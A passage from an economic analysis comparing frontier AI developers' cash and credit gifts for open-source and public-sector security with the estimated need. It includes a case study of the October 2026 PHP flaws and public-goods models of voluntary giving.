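The smaller figure is roughly what it would cost to write the programs again once. The larger figure is what companies would pay if each had to develop the programs for itself, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. It is about 2,000 times as large because so many companies use the same code. It is also very uncertain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

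The $4.15 billion is the cost of rewriting the code, but the code already exists, and a new version would have new flaws. The $8.8 trillion is the benefit of having the software at all. Security spending protects only part of that benefit, because it prevents only some of the harm from attacks, and a flaw in a library rarely makes the library worthless. Neither number therefore measures how much funding is needed. A campaigner who asked for 1% of the value of open source could mean $41.5 million or $88 billion, and neither amount would be well supported.

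The valuation does show that users could easily afford the work, since $400 million a year is less than 0.01% of $8.8 trillion. It also offers a check on the cost of maintenance, because about 3,000 programmers produce more than 90% of the value on either measure. Paying each of them $300,000 a year would cost $900 million. The extra money needed for security is probably well below that, because employers already pay many of them for this work and they spend much of their time on new features.

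### Elections and biosecurity

The 2024 grants show what some election defences cost. International IDEA's workshops cost about $140,000 each, so one a year in 100 countries would cost $14 million. Classes like those OATS developed for older people, at $450,000 a country, would cost another $22.5 million in 50 countries. If the workshops and classes don't make voters harder to deceive, though, the need for them is zero, and countries should spend the money on something else. Testing them first would cost far less than the combined $36.5 million.

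Spending on biosecurity is harder to estimate because the losses could be enormous and the chances are unknown. Suppose a man-made pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If the chance is one in 1,000 each year, the expected annual loss is $10 billion, and a limit of 37% of expected loss would justify spending up to $3.7 billion a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the limit falls to $370 million. If AI raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000, it adds $2 billion of expected loss and justifies up to $740 million of extra spending.

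These calculations use the Gordon–Loeb model well beyond its intended purpose, and a society that wants to avoid catastrophe might reasonably spend more. They mainly show that a small disagreement about the odds can change the estimate by billions. Adding up the cost of each task would be more reliable. A monitoring network, for instance, has a known number of laboratories, staff and samples, and most of it would be worth having for natural outbreaks too.

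### Who should pay for which part

Users should pay for protection that mainly benefits them. This includes most of the cost of installing fixes and the $250,000 that the hospital in the example would spend in its own interest. Governments have the strongest reason to pay where an attack would harm many other people or where users are too poor to protect themselves.

The most natural part of the cost to ask developers to fund is the part that AI adds. They profit from models that have increased the number of reports and made attacks easier, while volunteers do much of the extra work. But the flaws existed before the models found them, and attackers would eventually have found some of them anyway. Developers could also argue that their tools reduce the cost of defence. These are good reasons to subtract the savings from the added cost, but the savings may be small for a volunteer with four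 times as many reports to read.

The table below gives a range for each type of defence. The rows do not add up to a total, because the first two overlap and the third is the cost of a single flaw. The ranges for water, hospitals and local government run from a quarter of to four times the totals based on the illustrative assumptions above.

| Type of defence | Total need | Part that AI adds | Main payers | Basis |
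|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining critical open-source software | $40–900 million a year | $11–240 million a year | Users, governments and developers | Low end of the 2022 plan, and wages for 3,000 programmers |
| Patching all open-source software behind the internet | $31 million to $168 billion, once | Most of it | Users, governments and developers | Forum estimate, with a middle value of $1.9 billion |
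| Installing one widespread fix | $71–713 million per flaw | Depends on how many more flaws AI finds | Businesses that use the software | IBM and Red Hat's model, with 2 to 20 hours per application |
| Small US water utilities | $125 million to $2 billion a year | Unknown, probably the smaller part | Customers and governments | Illustrative |
| Small US hospitals | $100 million to $1.6 billion a year | Unknown, probably the smaller part | Hospitals and governments | Illustrative |
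| Small US local governments | $125 million to $2 billion a year | Unknown, probably the smaller part | Taxpayers | Illustrative |
| Election workshops and classes | $14–37 million a year, if they work | Most of it | Governments and donors | Costs of the 2024 grants |
| Biosecurity | Unknown | Unknown | Governments | Depends on the odds of a pandemic |

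## Comparing what is given with what is needed

In 2026, frontier developers' gifts to open-source software were worth between 5% and 570% of the yearly cost of the work that AI has added. The range is wide because estimates of the need differ and most of the gifts are usage credits.

### The ratios for each type of defence

Open source received or was promised about $12.8 million in cash for 2026. This includes the four developers' $10 million joint gift, assuming the foundations spend it within a year. The rest is $1.5 million for Apache, $0.75 million for Python and roughly $0.5 million from GitHub's fund. Credits for open source add $50 million at face value: $35 million from Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, $10 million from OpenAI's cyber grants and $5 million from GitHub.

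The donor cost in the table below assumes that recipients use 60% of their credits and would have bought a quarter of that use anyway. Each dollar of use costs Anthropic 15 cents and OpenAI 60 cents to serve. For GitHub's credits, the table uses a guess of 40 cents. On these figures, the open-source credits cost the donors about $13 million.

The row for utilities, hospitals and local governments includes all of the $660 million that defenders would use in 2026 if they used OpenAI's $1 billion pledge at an even rate. This overstates these groups' share, because banks, nonprofits and maintainers will use some of it.

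| Type of defence | Yearly need | Cash only | Cash plus donor cost of credits | Cash plus face value of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, all security work, 2026 | $40–900 million | 1–32% | 3–66% | 7–157% |
| Open source, work added by AI, 2026 | $11–240 million | 5–116% | 11–238% | 26–570% |
| Small US utilities, hospitals and local governments, 2026 | $350 million to $5.6 billion | None confirmed | 5–80% | 12–193% |
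| Election workshops and classes, 2024 | $14–37 million | 5–14% | 5–14% | 5–14% |
| Election workshops and classes, 2026 | $14–37 million | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Biosecurity | Unknown | No ratio | No ratio | No ratio |

Cash, including promises, exceeds the added open-source need only at the lowest estimate of that need, $11 million. That estimate covers only the flaws Anthropic reports, at one day of work each, so the true need is almost certainly higher. Confirmed payments total $4 million, which covers between 2% and 36% of the added need.

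The table leaves out Project Glasswing's $100 million in credits because many of them probably went to companies that could have paid. Counting all the credits as help for open source would raise the face-value ratio from 26% to 68% at the highest estimate of added need.

### How giving has changed from year to year

| Year | Cash | Credits at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Part of OpenAI's $1 million | Rest of OpenAI's $1 million |
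| 2024 | $2 million | $0.2–0.8 million |
| 2025 | None confirmed | About $1 million |
| 2026 | $13–15 million | Up to $826 million |
| 2027, promised so far | $0.75 million | Up to $340 million |

These figures leave out the older Alpha-Omega funding from Google, Microsoft and AWS, which averaged about $5 million a year from 2022. If that funding is included, cash has roughly doubled since 2024, while the face value of the credits on offer has grown more than a thousandfold. OpenAI's pledge accounts for four-fifths of the 2026 credits.

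The only cash clearly promised for 2027 is the second half of Anthropic's gift to Python. Some of the joint gift may also be for 2027, since the donors didn't say what period it covers. But a foundation deciding today whether to hire an engineer for two years can't rely on that.

### Why credits can't fill a gap in staff

Suppose an open-source project needs one engineer at $300,000 a year and $20,000 of computing. A gift of $320,000 in computing credits equals 100% of the total, but the project can use only $20,000 of the credits, about 6% of what it needs, and it still has no engineer.

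Credits can reduce the need for staff. If a model took over half of the engineer's work, the project would save $150,000 in wages but still have to pay for the other half. Doubling the credits wouldn't change that unless the model could also do the remaining work.

This is a serious problem for the row on utilities, hospitals and local governments, because that estimate of need consists entirely of wages. A model cannot save specialists' time at a small water utility that has no security specialist. The training and hands-on support in OpenAI's pledge could help, but their share of the $1 billion is unknown. The 193% in the table is therefore very poor evidence that these organisations have enough help.

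The joint cash gift, including AWS's share, would pay about 42 engineers for one year if the foundations spent all of it on wages. It would pay for 21 if they spent about half on engineers, as Alpha-Omega has been doing with its money. Handling the flaws that Anthropic alone reports takes 35 to 106 engineers.

A single ratio for all types of defence would hide these differences. Giving in 2026 totals about $839 million at face value, which is between 13% and 208% of the combined need for open source, small public services and elections. Cash alone comes to between 0.2% and 3% of that need.

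### What the companies can afford

Anthropic (2026) announced in May that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. As Willison (2026) explains, companies typically calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation announced in March, from all its donors together, is about 0.03% of that:

$12.5 million ÷ $47 billion = 0.027%

Anthropic takes in that much in about two hours and 20 minutes. If its own share was $2.5 million, that took 28 minutes.

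A run rate can overstate or understate a year's revenue, but other measures give similarly small percentages. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was $35 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The joint gift is 0.04% of that, or 0.02% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate of nearly $68 billion a year.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because its first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion annualised, comes from press reports that appear to rest on unnamed sources. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing next year, which would give outsiders better accounts.

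The next table compares each company's gifts for 2026, including all of OpenAI's six-month pledge, with a year's revenue:

| | Cash only | Cash plus donor cost of credits | Cash plus face value of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue of $35 billion | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| OpenAI, revenue of $22.8 billion (unnamed sources) | 0.01% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

OpenAI's cash figure assumes that it paid an equal share of the joint gift. OpenAI looks far more generous than Anthropic on the other two measures, but only if defenders use its credits. If they use a tenth of the credits instead of 60%, OpenAI's cost falls to about 0.3% of revenue. OpenAI's sales have probably grown since the first quarter, which would lower all three percentages.

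### Why revenue alone doesn't settle the question

A company has to pay its costs out of revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the first nine months.

Its net loss for those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but that figure makes the company look much poorer than it is. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. On an adjusted basis, Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half. Under a rule that companies should give 1% of operating profit, its contribution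 would therefore be $16 million or nothing, depending on which measure the rule used.

Cash is a better guide to whether Anthropic could pay more. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. It also owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, mostly for computing. If Anthropic alone paid for the open-source work that AI adds, the highest estimate of the cost is $240 million a year. That equals 0.3% of what it owes within 12 months, but would have made its nine-month operating loss about a fifth larger.

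Anthropic has promised larger sums for other purposes. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, roughly 30 to 40 times its cash for open source in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts this at about 847 million shares, which were worth $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, but Anthropic has not set aside any of it for outside defence. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the ledger's rules count its money only when it reaches an outside recipient.

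If a gift is a small share of a company's revenue, the company can afford to give more. To show that it has underpaid, a critic also needs an estimate of the unmet need and a reason why this company should pay for it. If the added work cost only $10 million a year, the joint gift would more than cover it, even at 0.03% of one donor's revenue. Anthropic's revenue could also double because more offices use Claude to write reports, which would not add to the bug reports that maintainers receive.

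### What other software companies pay

The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started in October 2024, offers a standard based on what other companies do. Members pay maintainers or open-source foundations at least $2,000 a year for each full-time developer they employ, and publish what they paid. Only cash payments count, not cloud credits or the wages of employees who maintain open-source programs. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that the organisers hope social pressure will persuade more companies to join.

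By October 2026, its 37 members had paid about $8.4 million in total, according to Sentry's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*. Sentry gave $1 million in its latest year, up from $750,000. Nearly half of the $1 million went to hundreds of maintainers through a service that works out which packages Sentry uses, and $60,000 went to the Python Software Foundation.

The Open Source Pledge's members are small companies. Its list from late November shows 37 members with about 800 developers in total, 160 of them at the largest company. The members had paid $4.6 million in the past year, or about $5,700 per developer, nearly three times the pledge's minimum. Anthropic's cash gifts to open source for 2026 total between $4.75 million and $7.25 million, depending on whether its April gift was new money. Together, the pledge's members gave almost as much as the lower figure.

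Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The number who count as developers is unknown, so this table tries three shares:

| Share of staff who are developers | At the $2,000 minimum | At the members' average | At Sentry's rate of $7,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10.6 million | $30 million | $40 million |
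| Half | $5.3 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| A quarter | $2.7 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |

Anthropic meets the minimum if fewer than 45% of its employees are developers, or fewer than 68% if the April gift was new. It may well meet the minimum, especially because the Pledge uses the average number of developers over a period and Anthropic has been growing quickly. But it would fall short of the members' average even if only a quarter of its employees were developers. None of the five best-known frontier AI companies is on the members' list, though a company can pay the minimum without joining.

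The standard is probably too low for an AI developer. It uses the number of software developers a company employs as a rough measure of how much the company relies on open-source software, but Anthropic says its models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Anthropic also brings in $6.6 million of revenue per employee, compared with $2.5 million at Google, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. A payment of $2,000 per employee would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its revenue and Google 0.08%.

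The Pledge also covers only what a company owes as a user of open source. A company whose models send maintainers hundreds of extra reports a month arguably owes something for the work of handling them too.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

For the open-source work that AI has added, a reasonable middle case uses a need of $50 million a year, $12.8 million in cash and credits at their cost to the donor. Giving then covers 52% of the need. The table changes one assumption at a time, then all of them together:

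| Assumption | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Need of $11 million or $240 million | 238% | 11% |
| Credits at face value or worth nothing | 126% | 26% |
| Cash of $15.3 million or only the $4 million confirmed as paid | 57% | 35% |
| All three together | 593% | 2% |

The comparison depends most on the size of the need, and then on how much the credits are worth to the people who receive them. For a volunteer with a queue of reports, they are probably worth closer to zero than to face value, so 26% is a better estimate than 126%. Whether the donors have paid the promised cash matters less, because even the full amount is small.

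For utilities and local governments, the answer depends mainly on how much of OpenAI's $1 billion they use and whether they have anyone to act on the results. Narrowing the estimate of open-source need would require asking maintainers of the 200 most critical projects how many hours a month they spend on AI-generated reports. At about $170 an hour, the rate for a $300,000 engineer who works 220 days a year, an average of 10 hours a month per project would add about $4 million a year in costs, and 500 hours would add about $200 million.

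## Checking whether help led to repairs: the PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in the programming language PHP let us judge voluntary help by its results. About 70% of websites use PHP. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) lists Facebook, Wikipedia and WordPress among the sites and software that run on it or started with it. Either flaw could let an attacker run their own code on a web server without logging in. AI developers helped to find both flaws and prepare the fixes. But PHP's developers had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, and several governments took websites offline as a precaution when the fixes came out on 21 October 2026.

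### Who pays for PHP

The PHP Foundation is a non-profit that pays programmers to work on the language. Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. The PHP Foundation gives these figures for 2025:

| | 2025 |
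|---|---|
| Donations | $730,534 |
| Fees for administration and payments | $85,343 |
| Received after fees | $645,191 |
| Spending | $784,376 |
| Deficit | $139,185 |

The deficit appears to be only $54,000 if the fees are left out. The foundation deliberately overspent to keep its programmers while it looked for more sponsors. From its start in 2021 to the end of 2025, it received about $458,000 more than it spent, enough to cover seven months of spending at the 2025 rate. It had 536 sponsors in 2025, substantially fewer than the year before. Its 15 largest sponsors include Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, and software companies such as JetBrains and Automattic, but no frontier AI developer.

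The foundation's whole budget would pay for fewer than three skilled engineers at OpenSSF's figure of $300,000 each. Its contractors nevertheless wrote 42% of the changes to PHP's core in 2025. The PHP community, not the foundation, makes decisions about the language, so donors can pay the foundation for more programmers but not for a particular decision.

### From the first sign to the fix

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned a two-month audit of PHP's code from the security company Quarkslab. It was PHP's first outside audit in years, and *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (PHP Foundation, 2025) says "budget constraints" limited its scope. The auditors did not report the flaw. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), a core developer noticed it while repairing something else the auditors had found. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found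 a way that worked, and the team turned to clearer problems.

The security team also couldn't agree on a repair. One option would have broken existing programs, another would have made websites easier to crash, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix. Work on the repair stopped and restarted for months.

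The next help came indirectly from AI developers. In spring 2026, Alpha-Omega gave the PHP Foundation a grant from the $12.5 million joint gift for a six-month, full-time security post. Volker Dusch, an experienced PHP programmer, took the job of helping the many projects built with PHP. In about a month, he and his helpers scanned over 300 popular packages, talked to 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of possible flaws, which led to nearly 100 public fixes. He counted a fix shared by about 200 code repositories only once, which makes the total more trustworthy.

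But in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, Dusch wrote that he had not yet had time to help PHP itself much, though he planned to do more on its core in the following months. He also found that AI tools gave much poorer results on the core than on ordinary packages, because a language is more complex and it is less clear what counts as an attack on it.

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers check each AI finding before a maintainer sees it, then help to write and test a patch. Projects also get ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and usage credits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) doesn't name PHP among the first participants, but on 30 July Calif, another partner in the programme, began auditing PHP at the foundation's request. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every run on AISI's simulated network.

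On 11 August, a researcher at Calif reported a working attack on PHP with the same cause as a problem from 2024, and OpenAI's researchers reported that cause the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, sent its own report on 24 August, and OpenAI found more ways to attack PHP in September. The PHP Foundation made fixing the flaws its top priority, and the fixes came out 71 days after the first report.

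The final two days went badly. The flaws' reference numbers leaked on 20 October, so the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack. Chainguard, the company behind the Athena coalition, then released software containing the fix before everyone else could get it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard did not respond to questions about the early release.

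Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among them. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

### What the voluntary help achieved

PHP's developers had known about a memory problem for two years but not whether it was dangerous. The most valuable help they got was a working attack, which proved that it was. Access to AI models also helped with testing. The PHP team used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and group those with the same cause, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). People still made every decision and worked on every patch.

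The early warnings probably prevented some break-ins. The companies that package PHP, the large website hosts and several governments heard about the flaws in advance, so many could update as soon as the fixes were released. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, had expected a wave of mass hacking and concluded that the flaws had largely stayed secret. Three weeks after the release, a security consultant told ITPro that there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

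The warnings don't fully explain the outcome, since the flaws were also hard to exploit on real websites. They also came too late for some people. Two days after the release, Barron said the foundation had no evidence of attacks before the flaws became public, but Amazon later reported some such attacks.

It is uncertain how much of this help would have come anyway. Wiz found the problem independently 13 days after Calif, so without Patch the Planet the warning might have come only two weeks later. That delay could still matter a great deal if attackers were already using the flaws. Wiz belongs to Google, so its report may count as voluntary help from another frontier developer, although Wiz sells security and gains publicity from such a find.

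OpenAI's launch announcement gives no monetary value for Patch the Planet, so the ledger lists the company's credits and staff time as unknown amounts. It also lists Google's staff time as an unknown amount.

### What it did not supply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alpha-Omega all became involved in 2026, so it would be unfair to blame their programmes for the security team's failure to choose a repair in 2024 or 2025. But nothing in those programmes deals with that kind of delay. Patch the Planet sensibly leaves maintainers in charge of what to release, so a disagreement among them can still hold up a patch for as long as it did before.

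Core developers were also still scarce. Barron said in October that PHP was getting nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, without a matching rise in contributors. Since July the security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*. If each of those reports took a day, they would have occupied more than one engineer full time from July until the October release, though some were probably much quicker to reject. The same few people also had to repair the most serious flaws in the language's recent history.

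Old installations were the largest gap. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed a version that the project no longer supports. This is a minimum because many servers hide their version number. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* puts the share at nearly 73% of installations, which may overstate the danger because companies that distribute Linux often backport security fixes without changing the version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

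The PHP project published repaired source code for three unsupported versions, @IT reports, though its rules did not require it to. Ondřej Surý is one of the people who turn PHP's source code into installable packages. He has done this as a volunteer for over 20 years and has a full-time job elsewhere. He had the new packages ready in advance, which helped many people, but much of the web's protection depended on work he did in his spare time.

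After the incident, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling such flaws and asked outsiders how to fix old versions of software that no longer get updates, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). It also raised the idea of scanning the whole internet and repairing websites automatically. Automatic repairs might reach owners who ignore warnings, but most would have to trust a stranger to change their server.

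### Whether more money would have prevented the delay

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the security team's decision-making and its lack of resources. The foundation was asking for money in the same statement, which gave it a reason to stress the lack of resources but not to admit poor decision-making, so that admission is more believable.

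More money would probably have helped. Only a few developers understood the relevant part of PHP, and they had many other duties. With two more, the team could have built each of the competing repairs and measured how many programs each one broke, instead of arguing about what it might break. Hiring two engineers at $300,000 each would have raised the foundation's spending by about three-quarters but used less than 5% of the joint gift. The foundation also says that without its existing funding, several people could not have worked on the fix full time in 2026.

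On the other hand, the options all had real drawbacks, and a larger team can be slower when everyone has to agree. No one had shown that the flaw was dangerous, so even a well-funded team might have left it for later. The team made no progress for months, but after Calif proved that the attack worked, the team chose a repair and finished it in ten weeks.

That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the foundation had also hired more people for security by August 2026. The fear of a bad fix was also reasonable. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to release patches for seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete.

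More money would probably have shortened the delay, but might well not have prevented it on its own. Changing the rules could have helped as much at almost no cost. The security team now plans to allow majority decisions and to involve the foundation's leaders earlier in hard cases, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*. A majority can still choose a bad repair, but extra engineers would make that less likely by testing it first.

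### What donors gave afterwards

The foundation asked companies, website hosts, cloud providers and governments for long-term funding. As of 4 December, the ledger lists no named cash gift from any of them to the foundation since the release. The foundation may have received smaller or unannounced donations, which anyone can look for in its public transactions.

OpenAI used its announcement of 21 October to promote $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders, as IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站* reports. It had already pledged this in September. The pledge's face value is almost 1,300 times the foundation's yearly spending, but none of it is known to be cash for PHP. OpenAI also released a free tool for checking which version of PHP a server runs, and called for more funding and resources for defenders.

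Governments mostly gave advice. American, British and Japanese authorities told organisations to patch, and the British also told organisations that couldn't patch to disconnect. This advice was useful but didn't fund any maintainers. The German agency that commissioned the 2024 audit was already one of the foundation's main sponsors.

The clearest increase in giving went to Surý, who received about as much in 24 hours as he normally gets in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý*. He described the usual amount as modest. People gave to a volunteer whose name was in the news, while the programmers who had spent ten weeks on the fix are less well known. Nils Adermann, who sits on the foundation's board, doubted that the crisis would bring lasting support and worried that people "will just not care enough", according to Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding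 for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026).

### What to ask of any programme

After a week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. Those are reasonable numbers to publish after a week. After six months, a donor should be able to report how long repairs took, how many users installed them, and whether the people it paid for are still there:

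| Measure | What to publish | Result for PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from the first sign, and from the first proof, to a fix that works | About two years from the first sign; 71 days from proof to the first fix, 100 to the November correction |
| Share installed | Share of systems with the fix after 7, 30 and 90 days | Unknown, with perhaps half never getting it |
| Staff retained | Funded posts still filled a year after the grant ends | Too early to know |

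The time to fix depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI can fairly say that the repair took about two months, because its programme had no part in the earlier delay. A project's own record should start in 2024 so that it includes that delay. The November correction also matters, because a programme that stops measuring at the first release rewards teams for rushing.

Outsiders can't use version numbers to measure what share of servers have the fix, for the same reason that estimates of old PHP installations range from 15% to 73%. Large hosting companies know what their customers run, so a donor could ask a few of them to report how many servers have the fix. Those reports would leave out small organisations that run their own servers. These organisations are probably the slowest to update, so the donor would also need to survey some of them.

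Dusch's post was for six months, so the first test for staff is close. Part of his job was to plan how the work would continue afterwards. If the foundation had to pay for the post itself, at $300,000 a year, its deficit would roughly triple from the 2025 level.

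## Predicting how much companies will give without compulsion

The ledger lists no named cash gift to the PHP Foundation since the flaws of October 2026. This would not surprise economists, because PHP's users can let others pay. Economic models of public goods help predict how far gifts will fall short, how a levy would affect them, and which kinds of help companies have their own reasons to give.

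### Why each donor stops too early

In 1954 Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good is worth buying. Someone buying a laptop compares its price with their own benefit, but a public good benefits many people at once, so their benefits have to be added together. Under Samuelson's condition, a group should keep spending until the combined benefit of a little more equals its cost (Bergstrom 2002, *Allocation and Distribution*).

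Suppose G is the total spent on defence, in millions of dollars, whoever pays. Five developers each gain 20·ln(G) from it, where ln is the natural logarithm, and everyone else together gains 900·ln(G). These numbers are illustrative. The logarithm means that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so raising spending from $100 million to $200 million does as much good as raising it from $10 million to $20 million.

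When the total is G, another dollar is worth 20/G dollars to one developer. That is $2 when G is 10, but only 50 cents when G is 40. A developer deciding alone stops when the total reaches 20, including what the others gave. All five together get 100/G from another dollar, so as a group they would continue to 100. Samuelson's condition also counts everyone else:

5 × 20/G + 900/G = 1, so G = 1,000

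The millions of other users do not make up the difference because each decides separately and would get back little of what it gave. For example, if a bank's own gain were 1·ln(G), where G is total giving, it would get back five cents for each dollar it gave when G was 20.

The table shows the results in millions of dollars. Gains are measured from a starting point of $1 million of defence.

| | Total defence | Each developer pays | Each developer's net gain | Net gain to everyone, including developers |
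|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers give separately | 20 | 4 | 56 | 2,976 |
| Developers run a joint fund | 100 | 20 | 72 | 4,505 |
| Efficient amount, developers pay all of it | 1,000 | 200 | −62 | 5,908 |
| Efficient amount, everyone pays in proportion to benefit | 1,000 | 20 | 118 | 5,908 |

A joint industry fund closes only 8% of the gap in spending, because developers still ignore the value of defence to everyone else. But it closes 52% of the gap in net gain, because the first dollars spent do the most good. The fund would therefore be well worth having, even though it would be far too small.

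A group of all five developers would also be hard to keep together. If one left and the other four chose the amount that was best for them as a group, they would spend 80 in total. The developer that left would gain 88 and pay nothing, whereas it would have a net gain of 72 if it stayed. Each member would therefore prefer to leave, as long as the others stayed.

The last two rows have the same total, so Samuelson's condition doesn't determine who should pay. If everyone paid in proportion to their benefit, each developer would pay the same $20 million as in the joint fund and get ten times as much defence. Economists call these payments Lindahl taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that governments can't easily collect them because nobody can observe how much each payer values the good, and payers have a reason to understate it.

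### How much the example depends on its assumptions

If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, developers giving separately will provide 2% of the efficient amount, because each gets 2% of the total benefit. If each doubling of spending instead halved the remaining harm, the efficient amount would be about seven times what developers gave separately. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, it would be 2,500 times as much. We can therefore be much more confident that developers will give too little than we can be about the size of the shortfall.

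The formulas also make each developer's giving independent of its wealth. Bergstrom considers this unrealistic for people, because rich communities would then want the same public services as poor ones. It may be more realistic for a company, which has little reason to spend more on defence unless it benefits more from that defence. If so, Anthropic's cash gifts won't grow just because its revenue does.

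Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when donors' benefits relative to their costs differ, the donor with the highest ratio pays for everything and the rest pay nothing. If one developer gained 25·ln(G) and the others 20·ln(G), the first would give the whole 25. It could do better by publicly and credibly refusing to give before the others decided, because they would then provide 20 without it, although defenders would get 5 less in total.

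The $12.5 million gift of March 2026 does not fit the simple model. Five corporate groups contributed, and AWS, the only one whose share is known, gave exactly a fifth. The companies were either cooperating or getting something from their own gifts that the model leaves out.

### What a levy does to gifts

Suppose a law makes the five developers pay $2 million each for defence. If they had been giving $20 million in total and care only about how much defence receives, they will cut their gifts to $10 million, which economists call crowding out, and defenders will be no better off.

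Warr (1983) proved a general version of the result in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. Each donor divides its money between its own purchases and the public good. Once it has given as much as it wants to, the amount it spends on itself depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up the donors' budgets shows that this total depends on their combined income, not on how it is divided. Moving money between donors therefore leaves the total unchanged, because one gives more and the other gives less by the same amount. A small tax on donors that pays for the same good also leaves the total unchanged.

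The proof applies only when there is one privately funded public good, everyone who gains or loses money is already a donor, and nobody loses more than they were giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) found that larger transfers change who gives, and therefore the total.

The size of the levy therefore matters enormously in the example:

| Required funding | Gifts | Total defence |
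|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Required funding of 10 adds nothing to the total, while required funding of 1,000 eliminates the gifts and still raises the total fiftyfold. A levy can displace only the gifts that developers would otherwise make. Frontier developers' cash gifts for 2026 come to about $13–15 million, so defenders could lose at most that much cash in a year like 2026, although developers might also cut their credits.

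Laboratory tests of these predictions give mixed results. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* found that moving money between members of a group did not change the group's total giving, as Warr predicted, though individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory implies. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni taxed subjects to fund the good and found that their gifts did not fall by the full amount of the tax and that they cooperated more when taxed.

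### Donors who value their own gift

Donors who care only about the total given would be just as happy if someone else had paid. Assuming that all donors are like this makes it hard to explain why so many people give to charity. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that as an economy of such donors grows, the share of people who give shrinks to zero. Bernheim (1986) also found that this assumption has untenable implications.

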